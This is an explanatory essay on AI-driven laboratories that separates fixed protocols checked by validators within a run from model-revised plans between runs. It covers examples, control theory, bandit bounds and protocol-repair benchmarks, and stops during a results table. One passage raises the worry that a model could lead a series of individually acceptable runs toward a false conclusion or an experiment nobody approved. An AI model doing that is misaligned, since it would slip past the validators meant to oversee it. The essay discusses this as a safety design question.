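# AI-driven experiments with formal protocols: fixed plans within runs, adaptive plans between runs

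## From a language model's idea to a laboratory run

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine what the software chooses next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015, and breaks its cycle into steps: represent current knowledge, select an experiment, translate it into an executable protocol, execute it, analyse the data, and update the model. Both the choice of experiments and their execution must be automatic. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that fall short: a scripted pipetting robot, which is not adaptive if a person picks each experiment, and an adaptive optimisation algorithm, which has no physical component if a person performs every operation.

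A cloud laboratory is a highly automated facility that researchers use remotely. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers use central software to configure experiments, start them and analyse the results. The customer can also be a program. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 planned experiments for the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

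Self-driving laboratories have commonly used statistical methods to choose experiments from a space that people defined beforehand. Aspuru-Guzik (2026) writes in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can only run the procedures they were built for. A language model can write a new procedure from a one-line goal, which adds a lot of flexibility but also makes mistakes more serious. King writes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

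One response is to let the model plan experiments but not intervene while the machines are working. The *proposer* is the language model that suggests the next experiment, or the agent built on it (a program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools such as search). A *formal protocol* is an experimental procedure written in a language with fixed syntax and meaning, so that software can check and execute it. The *validator* is the software that checks a formal protocol against a *specification*, the written conditions that every permitted run must satisfy, and accepts or rejects it before it may run. The *compiler* translates an accepted protocol into commands for particular devices. A *run* is one uninterrupted execution of one accepted protocol, during which the plan cannot change. A *campaign* is a series of runs with a single objective, in which the plan can change between runs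 based on earlier results.

### One experiment in six stages

Serial dilution is about the simplest experiment that involves all of this. A chemist repeatedly dilutes a solution by the same factor to see how an instrument or a culture responds over a wide range of concentrations. The usual vessel is a 96-well plate, a plastic tray with 8 rows and 12 columns of small wells. Opentrons' *Tutorial*, a beginner's guide from a maker of pipetting robots, works through the procedure with dyed water.

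Suppose the campaign aims to find the range over which a plate reader's readings stay proportional to the amount of dye. A plate reader measures how much light each well of a plate absorbs. The model proposes an experiment in ordinary language: dilute the dye two-fold from each column to the next, do the same in all eight rows, and read the plate.

The next stage is to *formalise* the proposal, which the language model often does too. In the Opentrons version, the formal protocol is a Python file, which needs only a dozen or so lines of code. It specifies the exact type of plate, reservoir and tip rack, gives each a slot on the robot's deck, and then lists the transfers. The robot puts 100 µL (microlitres) of water into every well. It adds 100 µL of dye to each well of column 1, mixes, and moves 100 µL from column 1 to column 2, from 2 to 3, and so on to the end of the row. Each move halves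 the concentration, so column $k$ holds dye at $1/2^k$ of its original strength, from 1/2 in column 1 to 1/4,096 in column 12.

Software *validates* the file by working out what it would do before anything moves. The plate needs 96 × 100 µL of water, or 9.6 mL. One compartment of the reservoir can hold 15 mL, enough for one plate but not two. Each well contains 200 µL just after it receives its share of dye, which is exactly its rated capacity. If the model had written 120 µL instead of 100, the file would still be correct Python, but the first well would receive 240 µL, which is 40 µL over capacity.

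Such checks also need the *laboratory state*, meaning the current condition of the equipment and materials, including volumes, positions, temperatures and stocks. For example, a compartment that can hold 15 mL may contain only 3 mL. Opentrons does not require a Python protocol to declare its starting liquids, so a validator that reads only the file can miss a shortage. In Yang and colleagues' design, the software keeps a central record of the laboratory state and checks each experiment against it.

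*Compiling* turns a few instructions into many. The line that distributes the water becomes nearly 200 actions, and the whole protocol becomes about 1,000 steps. For one robot, compiling is most of what is needed to run the protocol. A laboratory with many shared instruments also needs scheduling, so Yang and colleagues' compiler produces a graph of tasks, which a scheduler fits to the available instruments. A last layer of software converts each task into the instrument manufacturer's commands.

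The robot then *executes* the steps without waiting for the language model, which takes about half an hour with a single-channel pipette. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the run, may block a command or pause or stop the run, but it does not design a new experiment. At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, the machinery stops if a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student receives an alert and can log in remotely to look through the cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

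Finally, the laboratory returns the absorbance of every well and, ideally, a record of what the machines did and what stocks remain. The model reads these data and proposes the next run.

The language model acts at the first stage, usually at the second, and again once the data are in. Some systems also use a model during the run. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a guard for pipetting robots in which a model that reads images is used when the camera's view of a well is ambiguous, but only to decide whether to pause.

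A real serial dilution shows how data from one run can improve the protocol for the next. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an agent working through a system called VERID had to measure how linearly the absorbance of four dyes follows their concentration over 11 two-fold dilution steps. Its first protocol set the pipette tip at zero height above the bottom of the well. An operator reviewed video taken through the side of the transparent plate and found two physical failures that compounded each other at that height. The agent then rewrote the protocol with a clearance of 1.5 mm. Xu and colleagues insist on separating the conditions that software commands from the conditions that the apparatus realises, and this case shows how the two can differ.

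A different problem occurred when the refined protocol ran. The plate reader went into an unexpected state after all the pipetting was done. VERID keeps a *digital twin*, a software model of the laboratory's state that is kept in sync with the real laboratory, so the agent could plan a follow-up that started from the finished plate. It moved the plate out of the reader, calibrated the empty chamber and took the measurements without wasting any liquid.

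### Why the model's text does not go straight to the machines

A model that can write Python could in principle control the robot directly. Coding agents ordinarily write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. In a laboratory, every attempt uses resources, and Yang and colleagues point out that many operations are irreversible, because a consumed reagent is gone and a contaminated well stays contaminated.

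Many mistakes also produce no error message. According to *PRISM* (2026), procedures from language models look plausible but often leave parameters unspecified, ask for something physically infeasible or put steps in the wrong order. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test set by damaging sound biological protocols while keeping them readable. They deleted the step that stops a labelling reaction before the cells are washed, changed a protocol so that it prepared one number of samples but later used reagents for another, or replaced "500 µL" with "an appropriate amount". Software that translates such a text faithfully can produce what they call "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment."

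The dilution example can go wrong in this way. *AEGIS* planted faults in its test protocols, including a serial dilution that runs in the wrong direction. If every volume in the tutorial's procedure is cut to 50 µL, and source and destination are swapped in the line that moves liquid along the row, the pipette carries water from column 2 into column 1, then from column 3 into column 2, and so on. No well holds more than 150 µL, and the robot can make every motion. The run finishes normally, with all the dye in column 1, practically plain water in columns 2 to 11, and nothing in column 12. A check on volumes would accept this protocol. To reject it, a check would need some information about what a dilution is for.

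Other mistakes are easier to catch if there is a check for them. A model's plan may require heating from a robot with no heater, or require a robot with no gripper to carry a plate to the plate reader. Ordinary prose, and even ordinary code, doesn't require the model to specify which device will perform each step.

Li and colleagues give a second reason for putting a formal protocol between the prose and the device code. When a model translates prose directly into device code, its interpretation of the science and its instructions for the hardware end up in the same file. If the experiment fails, it is hard to tell which was wrong, and the code is of little use on another machine. Supporting many kinds of hardware takes substantial work. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common interface between agents and instruments, reports that the A-Lab's control software maintains 28 devices of 16 types,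 and that each type needs an adapter written by hand.

### Origins

Automated chemistry used formal protocols before it used language models. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019), the Chemputer, a modular chemistry robot from the University of Glasgow, made three pharmaceutical compounds without human intervention, with yields and purities comparable to or better than those of manual work. Chemists had to translate each synthesis into low-level hardware instructions by hand. Mehr, Craven and colleagues removed much of that labour in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis* (2020) with XDL, a language that describes a synthesis in steps such as "add", "evaporate" and "separate" without specifying the robot. Software drafted the XDL from published prose, a chemist corrected the draft, and a compiler fitted it to the hardware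 and reported any missing module. The group ran 12 syntheses from the literature this way, including one of the anaesthetic lidocaine with a 53% yield.

Coscientist, a 2023 system, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write experimental instructions and connected it to web search, documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation. King counts it among the systems that both designed and performed chemistry. For one task, it wrote a Python protocol for a pipetting robot with a heating and shaking module. The first version used a wrong command name for the module, so Coscientist looked up the documentation and corrected the file. The second version ran, although people still moved the plates by hand.

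### How common such laboratories are in 2026

Self-driving laboratories are spreading quickly from a small base. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 at the University of Toronto alone, but describes the consortium's seven shared facilities as still in the build phase. Sisson calls the A-Lab "one of a few sites" where the new infrastructure is taking shape. The two are presumably counting different things, since "self-driving laboratory" can mean a single automated bench or a facility that runs all night. In 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $380 million for 20 teams to build a national network of remotely accessible laboratories over four years. The network is meant to run workflows that its users program themselves.

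Everyday practice is further behind. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, observed that automation with machine learning is very common in the literature, but most science is still not done that way. Cenevo, a laboratory software company, surveyed 113 life science professionals in January 2026 and found that only 5% of laboratories had AI agents in full production, as SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) reports. The survey was small and run by a vendor. Its figure also covers AI agents in general, so the share of laboratories where a model's proposals reach machines is probably lower.

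An experiment can run smoothly and still produce an unsound result, as the A-Lab, the best-known of these laboratories, has already shown. In 2023 its team reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials on its own in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. The objections Sisson describes concern the interpretation of the products, not spills or collisions.

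A laboratory that holds the plan fixed during a run and lets a model revise it afterwards therefore raises two questions. The first is which errors a check before the run can rule out, given that the plan cannot change once the machines start. The second is which problems remain, since the same model reads every result and could lead a long series of individually acceptable runs to a false conclusion or to an experiment that nobody meant to approve.

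## What is fixed during a run and what may change between runs

Once the machines start, the program stays the same, but the actions can still vary because a program can respond to instrument readings. Which errors a check can rule out beforehand depends on what stays the same during the run.

To make this exact, number the runs of a campaign $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and write $s_t$ for the laboratory state before run $t$. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the history so far, meaning every earlier protocol together with the data and machine records from its run. Run $t$ then has four steps:

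1. The model uses $H_{t-1}$ to propose a protocol $p_t$.
2. The validator computes $V(p_t, s_t)$, which is either "accept" or "reject". After a rejection the model can revise the protocol and submit it again, since nothing has moved yet.
3. The machines execute $p_t$. Command number $k$ is $u_k = p_t(o_1, \dots, o_{k-1})$, where $o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}$ are the readings taken so far in this run.
4. The run ends, either because the program finishes or because a monitor stops it. The laboratory adds $p_t$ and the new records to the history, and the model can start on $p_{t+1}$.

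Earlier results affect the commands in step 3 only through $p_t$, and nobody consults the model until step 4. A runtime monitor can act during step 3 if its rules were also in place before the run started.

### Programs that branch

Suppose a protocol heats a flask until the sensor reads 60 °C. If that takes more than 20 minutes, it stops and reports a fault. A flask at room temperature might take 11 minutes and a cold one 14. If the heater is broken, the run ends after 20 minutes. The same program issues different commands in each case.

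Branches give the validator more to check. A plain list of actions has only one path, but ten yes/no decisions allow up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, and the specification has to hold on all of them. Simple limits make this checking much easier. If no path can heat the flask for more than 20 minutes, the validator can use that limit whichever path the run takes.

A condition can also be clearer than a timer. Yang and colleagues give the example of "incubate for 24 hours". Some incubator manuals recommend waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature, so the 24 hours could begin when the command is given or once the chamber is stable. A protocol that starts the clock at a defined reading removes this ambiguity. Scripts that can only use timers also tend to wait too long, because people add a safety margin when writing them.

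The table compares a branching protocol with some similar arrangements, using the same flask.

| Arrangement | What determines the next command | Heating the flask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of actions | The position in the list | Heat at full power for 12 minutes, then stop |
| Branching protocol | The accepted program and the readings so far | Heat until the sensor reads 60 °C, with a limit of 20 minutes |
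| Feedback control by ordinary software | A control rule and the latest readings | Keep adjusting the power to hold 60 °C |
| Live control by a model | A new decision by the model | Send the model the temperature and a camera image, and let it choose |

A single run often combines lists, branches and control rules. For example, the protocol sets a temperature, and a controller inside the heater calculates the power. The definition excludes only live control by the language model.

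The formula in step 3 doesn't exclude live control by itself. A language model with frozen weights is also a program that turns readings into commands, so a protocol could be the single line "ask the model what to do next" and still fit $u_k = p_t(o_1, \dots, o_{k-1})$. The definition therefore also needs the clause that forbids the protocol from calling the proposer. This clause matters in practice because a validator can work out beforehand what a thermostat might do, since the power always lies between zero and some maximum, whereas a call to a language model could return almost any command.

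By the same reasoning, some sophisticated software can run inside a protocol. The image-reading model in AEGIS can only affect whether the run pauses, so a validator can check both outcomes. Yang and colleagues' battery laboratory at Michigan measured the conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions at six listed concentrations from 0.43 to 2.58 mol/kg. A protocol could instead include a statistical optimiser that uses the measurements so far to choose the next concentration within that range. The run would then adapt after every measurement, but the program would stay fixed and the language model would not be involved.

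### Retries, repairs and single measurements

A robot that misses a pipette tip may try again, up to three times, if the protocol or the device software contains a retry loop. Such a loop is ordinary branching, but it needs an upper limit, because otherwise the run might never end and the model would never receive the results.

The effect of repeating an action also matters. Yang and colleagues point out that after a communication timeout, a script may not be able to tell whether the device carried out a command fully, partly or not at all. Retrying after a missed tip does little harm, but adding dye again can ruin the experiment. In the serial dilution, the first dose of dye already fills each well of column 1. If the confirmation is lost and the software repeats the command, the robot puts 300 µL into a well that holds 200 µL.

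Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose that every instrument call include its own timeout, retry and completion conditions, plus a key that lets the software recognise duplicate calls. They would also mark irreversible operations so that the software could forbid automatic retries or require a higher level of approval.

A repair after a fault belongs to the same run if the program already contains the recovery steps. If the model writes new steps, they form a new protocol, and the validator has to check it against the state that the fault left behind. VERID's agent did this when it planned a follow-up from the finished plate. The case is less clear when a person opens the machine, straightens a tilted plate and presses "resume". The program hasn't changed, but the laboratory may now be in a state that the validator never checked, so it seems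 safest to treat the remaining steps as a new run and check them again.

A run can also consist of a single measurement. The model proposes it, the validator accepts it, the instrument takes it, and the model receives the result. This meets the definition, but the model decides after each action, much as it would in live control.

### How long a run should be

Run length is therefore a design choice. A campaign of $T$ measurements can be one run, or $T$ runs of one measurement each, or anything in between. If each measurement takes $m$ minutes and each new run adds $c$ minutes for the model, the validator and the setup, then a campaign of $M$ runs takes

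$$T m + M c$$

minutes. For illustration, take 96 measurements of one minute each and 20 minutes for each new run. One long run takes just under 2 hours. Eight runs of 12 measurements take a little over 4 hours, and 96 single measurements take nearly 34.

The formula assumes that measurements happen one after another. When they can happen in parallel, short runs do even worse. If cells need a day to respond to a drug, a 96-well plate tests 96 conditions in a day, while testing them one at a time takes more than three months. Some equipment is also slow to switch settings. Yang and colleagues cite a plate reader that can take 12 hours to cool when users switch between assay temperatures, so a model that changed the temperature in every short run would leave the instrument idle most of the time.

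Short runs, however, let the model correct a bad plan before it has used up many samples. They also give the validator less to examine at once, which isn't always an advantage. In the reversed serial dilution, each transfer is acceptable on its own, but their order is wrong. If each transfer were a separate run, a validator that looked at one protocol at a time could not find the mistake.

Even the shortest run differs from live control because the laboratory has to be able to wait when the run ends. A run can therefore end only where the materials will keep, such as in a sealed plate, and not in the middle of a reaction. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, shows how long the wait can be. In one of its simulated tasks, a GPT-driven system spent about 30 minutes computing for about 50 seconds of robot action. The simulator stops its physics while a model computes, so nothing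 cooled, evaporated or reacted in those 30 minutes, as it could in a real laboratory.

### Chip factories and batch plants

Chip manufacturers use the same split and call it run-to-run control. Kosut, deRoover and colleagues explain in *Run-to-Run Control of Static Systems* that in most cases no sensor can directly monitor all the product's qualities during the process. Engineers therefore set the recipe beforehand, keep it fixed during the run, measure the product afterwards and adjust the recipe for the next run.

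The simplest rule corrects the recipe in proportion to the last error. If $r_{\text{nom}}$ is the standard recipe, $u_t$ the correction for run $t$, and $e_t$ the error in the product of run $t$, then

$$r_t = r_{\text{nom}} + u_t, \qquad u_t = u_{t-1} - \Gamma e_{t-1},$$

where $\Gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. When the engineers know how the recipe affects the product, they can choose $\Gamma$ so that a fraction $\mu$ of the error disappears each time. With $\mu = 0.5$, a film that is 8 ångströms too thick (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) is 4 too thick in the next run, then 2, then 1, if nothing else changes. The method is stable for $\mu$ between 0 and 2. With $\mu = 2.5$, the error goes from 8 to −12 to 18 and keeps growing.

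The best $\mu$ depends on the noise. Kosut and colleagues simulated the growth of an oxide film on silicon wafers, with a target thickness of 50 ångströms. The process settled after 2 runs with $\mu = 1$ and after about 30 with $\mu = 0.1$. But with $\mu = 1$ the controller corrects the whole of each error, including the part due to random variation. Under their noise model, the typical error is about 41% larger than the unavoidable noise with $\mu = 1$, and a few per cent larger with $\mu = 0.1$.

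The example also contains a feedback loop inside the run. Lamps heat the wafer from room temperature to 1,050 °C in about 10 seconds and hold it there for about 30 seconds, while a temperature controller adjusts the lamps using five sensors. The slower run-to-run controller measures the finished film at 21 points and changes five temperature settings for the next wafer. An automated laboratory has the same structure if a thermostat controls the heater during a run and a language model changes the plan between runs.

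In *Control and Monitoring of Semiconductor Manufacturing Processes*, Qin, Cherry and colleagues extend the idea to a whole factory. Their hierarchy has real-time control of the tools at the bottom, run-to-run control above it, and coordination across manufacturing steps at the top. After each step, software would measure what the step produced, take that result as given and replan the remaining steps. A laboratory could divide a long synthesis the same way, ending a run after each stage that leaves a stable intermediate product.

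Run-to-run controllers change the numbers in a recipe but keep its steps the same, and the proofs that they converge assume that the relation between recipe and result is reasonably well known. Qin and colleagues report that the process can become unstable when engineers estimate this relation badly. A language model can also replace the steps, so the proofs don't apply to it.

Batch plants, which make medicines or food in separate lots, have a related convention for recipes, which the International Society of Automation publishes as the ISA-88 standard. According to MAVERICK Technologies' *Addressing Batch Process Control with S88 Recipes*, the standard has four levels of recipe. A general recipe describes the product without reference to any site, and a site recipe adapts it to one site. A master recipe fits a particular group of equipment, and a control recipe belongs to a single batch.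 GlobalSpec's *Design Patterns for Flexible Manufacturing* compares the master recipe to an original document and the control recipe to a copy the plant makes for each batch.

The general recipe corresponds roughly to a procedure in a hardware-independent language such as XDL, and the control recipe to the accepted protocol for one run. The split is easy to picture with paper recipes, because correcting the original does not change a copy already on the factory floor.

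### What waiting costs in theory

How much does a campaign lose if the plan can change only a few times? Statisticians have answered this for a simplified problem, the multi-armed bandit. An experimenter has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ trials. Each trial of an arm gives a noisy reward around an unknown average. The *regret* is the total reward lost by not using the best arm every time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^\star - \mu^{(\pi_t)} \right),$$

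where $\mu^\star$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu^{(\pi_t)}$ that of the arm chosen in trial $t$.

In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied the case in which trials come in $M$ batches. They were motivated by clinical trials, where doctors treat a group of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next trial. Each choice may depend only on results from earlier batches. This is stricter than the rule for a laboratory run, because it does not allow the plan to branch on readings from the current batch.

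The case of two batches is easy to work out roughly. Spend $n$ trials comparing two arms, then use the apparent winner for the rest. The comparison costs at most about $n$. It can miss a difference of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which then costs up to $T/\sqrt{n}$ over the remaining trials. The two costs balance at $n = T^{2/3}$, so the regret also grows like $T^{2/3}$. With $M$ batches of well-chosen sizes, Perchet and colleagues found that the worst-case regret grows like

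$$T^{\,1/(2 - 2^{1-M})},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. An experimenter who adapts after every trial gets $T^{1/2}$. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of arms, which multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{K}$, and proved that no method can do substantially better.

For a campaign of 30,000 trials, the formula gives these values, leaving out $\sqrt{K}$ and the logarithmic factors:

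| Batches | Exponent | $T$ to that power, for $T$ = 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 965 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 362 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 244 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 205 |
| 30,000 | 1/2 | 173 |

Four batches, with only three chances to revise the plan, come within about 41% of full adaptation. In general, about $\log \log T$ batches are enough. With logarithms to base 2, $\log_2 30{,}000$ is about 14.9 and $\log_2 14.9$ is about 3.9, which again suggests four. (Natural logarithms would give 2.3. The theorem only describes how the number grows, so the table is the better guide.)

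Gao and colleagues' schedule for this case puts about 240 trials in the first batch, 3,600 in the second, 11,300 in the third and 14,900 in the last. The early batches are small because the experimenter still knows very little and would waste most of the trials in a large batch. After each batch except the last, the method drops the arms that are clearly worse. Choosing later batch sizes based on earlier results hardly improves the worst case.

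When the best arm is clearly better than the others, a fully adaptive experimenter loses much less than $\sqrt{T}$, so matching that performance takes more batches. It takes about $\log T$, or roughly 10 to 15 for 30,000 trials. With only $M$ batches, the regret bound includes a factor of $T^{1/M}$, which is about 13 for four batches and 2.8 for ten. The bound in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) has the same factor but counts each arm's contribution separately, so one arm close to the best doesn't make the bound equally bad for all the others.

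These numbers are only a rough guide for a laboratory because they omit large factors. For ten arms and 30,000 trials, the logarithms in Gao and colleagues' upper bound multiply to about 8, before an unspecified constant. That is much more than the difference between four batches and full adaptation. The theory also assumes a fixed list of arms whose average rewards never change, but a language model can invent an experiment that wasn't on the list, and a real instrument drifts. Finally, the theorem describes a well-designed statistical method, while a language model might use its three revisions poorly.

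Regret may also be the wrong measure. A doctor cares about every patient in the trial, but a chemist looking for a good catalyst mainly wants the final choice to be right and usually doesn't mind testing a few hundred bad ones first. However, a protocol that branches using an optimiser can adapt after every trial, so the bandit results may overstate how much is lost by keeping only the language model outside the run.

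A campaign of many inexpensive, repeatable trials needs surprisingly few changes of plan. This conclusion doesn't extend to experiments that a single late decision can ruin.

### When waiting is expensive

Suppose a starting material turns into the desired product, which then decays into waste, with rate constants of 0.10 and 0.05 per minute. The amount of product peaks after about 14 minutes, at 50% of the initial starting material. Half an hour later it has fallen to about 20%, so a model that took that long after the peak to decide to stop the reaction would lose more than half of the product.

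A fixed program can often handle this. If a sensor can follow the product, the protocol can include a rule to cool the flask as soon as the signal starts to fall. Without a sensor, one run can take samples at set times to find the peak, and the next can stop at 14 minutes. This spoils one flask, which is acceptable if flasks are cheap.

If the material is a patient's only biopsy, there may be no second trial in which to use what the laboratory learned from the first, whereas the bandit results assume that a bad trial is a small loss among thousands. The laboratory can reduce the risk by rehearsing the protocol on substitute material, or by dividing the sample and using the portions in separate short runs. If neither is possible, success depends on how well the people who wrote the protocol foresaw what might happen.

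### Whether the model should decide during the experiment

Yang and colleagues want AI agents to be able to change course in the middle of an experiment, as scientists do. They argue that a discovery can come at any time while someone is operating an instrument, and that when a scientist notices an unexpected clue, "intuition may prompt a real-time course change." The stack they built is more conservative. It compiles the experiment before running it and uses fixed rules to decide whether to pause, abort or recover when a device fails.

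Zhang and colleagues go further. They define four levels of autonomy:

- L1 is a scripted procedure or remote control by a person.
- L2 is carrying out a protocol with the help of vision.
- L3 is adapting to measurements within an experiment.
- L4 is improving hypotheses across batches while coordinating several instruments.

They aim for L3. In their design, software collects camera images, the robot's position and instrument readings in every decision cycle. A model then proposes the next arm movement and instrument calls, and a safety gate checks them before anything moves. One planned test is a titration in which the system adjusts how fast it adds a liquid according to pH, mass, colour or temperature. The main part of the design is untested because they haven't yet trained the model or completed the hardware and safety experiments.

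The levels aren't strictly ordered. A laboratory that runs plain scripts and lets a language model plan each new batch is at L1 during the run, but between runs it does much of what L4 describes. L3 also doesn't always require a live model. For example, "Add 0.1 mL, wait, read the pH, and repeat until it reaches 7" is a branching protocol that adapts to measurements, and a validator can check it in advance.

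*Labference* gives early evidence about live control. In its weighing task, a robot reads a scale and must add the one standard weight that brings the load to a target. Two vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, chose the right weight in 20% and 18% of 50 trials each. They often moved a weight competently but chose the wrong one. The GPT-driven system chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight, failing the other two because it dropped the weight.

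A strong general model can make the right choice during an experiment, although ten trials of an easy task are limited evidence. The choice only required subtraction. If the scale reads 150 g and the target is 200 g, the model has to add 50 g, which a fixed program could work out instantly. Ordinary software has more trouble detecting that a weight has slipped and working out how to pick it up again, so a live model seems most likely to help there.

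One reason to keep the model outside the run is to avoid waiting for its decisions, though this may matter less if models get faster. The stronger reason is that a validator can check the whole program, and look for a missing step near the end, before the robot uses any reagent. A check on a live model can only examine the next few actions, because the later ones don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their safety monitor, which leaves the unfinished part of an experiment undecided and doesn't treat predicted measurements as proof of future safety. A fixed protocol is also easier to repeat, because another laboratory can run the same file, while a live model might make different choices the second time.

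The disagreement is about how many important surprises people can foresee. The model can write a branch beforehand for a surprise that was foreseen. For others, the protocol can include a general rule that if any reading leaves its expected range, the system brings the experiment to a safe state, ends the run early and returns the data. After a short delay, the model can then revise the plan, which still goes through the validator. This works for a plate that can be refrigerated or a reaction that stops when cooled, but it fails when the material can't wait or when no sensor in the laboratory was measuring the relevant clue.

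## Turning a written procedure into a formal protocol

Nobody can correct the plan once the machines start, so the formal protocol has to contain everything a technician would normally work out at the bench. But King notes that many published protocols are incomplete or ambiguous. For example, a procedure for growing cells may not give the starting density.

### What prose leaves out

People infer a lot without noticing when they follow a written procedure. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (Shi, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a procedure that calls for 35 mL of water in a flask and then another 25 mL. An experimenter picks a flask that holds at least 60 mL, though neither instruction mentions that number.

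A 50 mL flask would pass any check that looks at one step at a time, since 35 and 25 are both below 50. To find the overflow, software has to carry the volume forward. If step $k$ adds $a_k$ and removes $r_k$, the volume afterwards is

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + a_k - r_k,$$

and the flask needs a capacity of at least the largest $v_k$. If the procedure removed 20 mL between the two additions, the largest volume would be 40 mL and the 50 mL flask would do. The required capacity depends on the whole sequence, and software can only calculate it if the formal protocol identifies "the flask" as the same flask in both steps.

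The table gives more examples. The centrifuge example under material flow comes from *Hierarchically Encapsulated Representation for Protocol Design in Self-Driving Labs* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the 2024 paper.

| What must be explicit | Wording in prose | What the formal protocol has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities | "Centrifuge the sample after adding the enzyme" | A speed and a duration |
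| Containers | "Transfer the mixture to a beaker" | A particular beaker that is large enough |
| Order | "Repeat the titration until the endpoint is reached, then record the volume" | Which steps repeat, and which come after the repetition |
| Material flow | "Centrifuge the tubes at 15,000 x g for 20 minutes" | That one mixture becomes separate layers, and which layer the next step uses |
| Completion conditions | The "endpoint" of the same titration | The reading that counts as the endpoint, and a limit on the number of repeats |

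"Room temperature" at least signals that a number is missing. The centrifuge instruction has no such signal, so software can find the gap only if it has a rule that every centrifugation needs a speed and a duration. A formal language can supply this rule by giving each operation a fixed set of slots, as XDL does for chemistry, so that software can easily detect an empty one.

Filling the slot is harder. Shi and Meng take "room temperature" to mean 20 to 25 °C. One of the translators described below always enters 20 °C and switches on a temperature-controlled plate, while another omits the temperature if the text doesn't give a number. The first approach produces a protocol that runs, but its result might differ from that of a chemist who worked in a 25 °C room.

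### LabCompiler, step by step

Li and colleagues' LabCompiler starts by repairing the written procedure. A language model looks for passages that may be faulty and proposes the smallest fix for each. The system then compares the revision with the original to check that the change removes the fault and alters nothing else. If the check fails, the model tries again, using the original, the revision and the objections. After 12 unsuccessful rounds, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and blocks it from automated execution.

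Ordinary software makes some of these checks, such as whether the report has all its required parts, and the model can't override them. Other checks need scientific judgement. The model may fill in a missing value only if the available evidence supports it, and otherwise leaves the question for a person. The system also records each change and the reason for it, so a reader can trace the repaired text back to the original. A protocol that passes is marked "verified", which Li and colleagues say does not prove that the science is correct.

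The model next turns the repaired prose into a graph called a semantic experiment graph. Each node is an operation and lists the materials and their roles, the quantities, the conditions, the operations that must come first, and the exact words the node came from. The graph does not yet specify physical wells or particular machines. An instruction such as "build a standard curve" becomes a note attached to a measurement, because it requires no machine action.

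Fixed rules then rewrite the graph, without a language model, using a vocabulary of 26 standard actions, including liquid transfer, incubation, centrifugation and plate reading. Mixing with a pipette, vortexing, shaking and inverting a tube are separate actions because one may not be an acceptable substitute for another. The rules convert "200 ul" and its variants to a common form but never fill in a missing number.

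One example is the instruction "Add 100 µL of blue dye reagent to every occupied well" for a plate with 17 occupied wells. The semantic graph contains a single operation with 17 targets, which the rules expand into 17 liquid transfers. Each transfer lists the dye as its source, one target, a volume of 100 µL and a link to the original operation. Later software can calculate the total dye needed (1.7 mL) or identify the specific transfer that would overfill a well. However, the number 17 comes from the model's reading of the text. If the plate actually holds 18 samples, all 17 transfers are still valid, but one sample gets no dye.

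Finally, LabCompiler assigns each step to a device or a person. It groups related actions, such as adding a liquid to a sample and mixing it, and looks for a device that can do the whole group. The catalogue has 45 devices, and a device must suit the type of action, the containers and the permitted ranges. If no device fits, LabCompiler gives the group to a person, with instructions and a list of what has to happen first. In a test on 50 protocols, grouping the actions raised the share of correct assignments from 61% to 73%.

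### How well the repairs work

Li and colleagues tested the repair step on 2,000 biological protocols, each with one planted fault. The set had 500 protocols for each of four kinds of fault: a missing step, a vague instruction, inconsistent steps, and a wrong value or reagent, such as incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C. A second set contained 259 protocols from student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts found and corrected the natural errors in these protocols.

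Two language models gave each repair 2 points if it was complete, 1 if it was partial, and 0 if it left the fault unresolved or introduced a new error. The table shows their average score for the planted faults on a scale of 0 to 100. "With memory" means LabCompiler could consult notes it had made from 400 other damaged protocols and their corrections.

| System | Missing step | Vague instruction | Wrong value or reagent | Inconsistent steps | Mean |
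| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LabCompiler with memory | 44.4 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 54.0 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 39.1 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 46.9 |
| Codex, a coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0 | 26.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 | 23.7 | 35.0 | 47.7 | 35.9 |

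Four other models (Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi-K3 and MiniMax-M3) averaged between 27 and 36.

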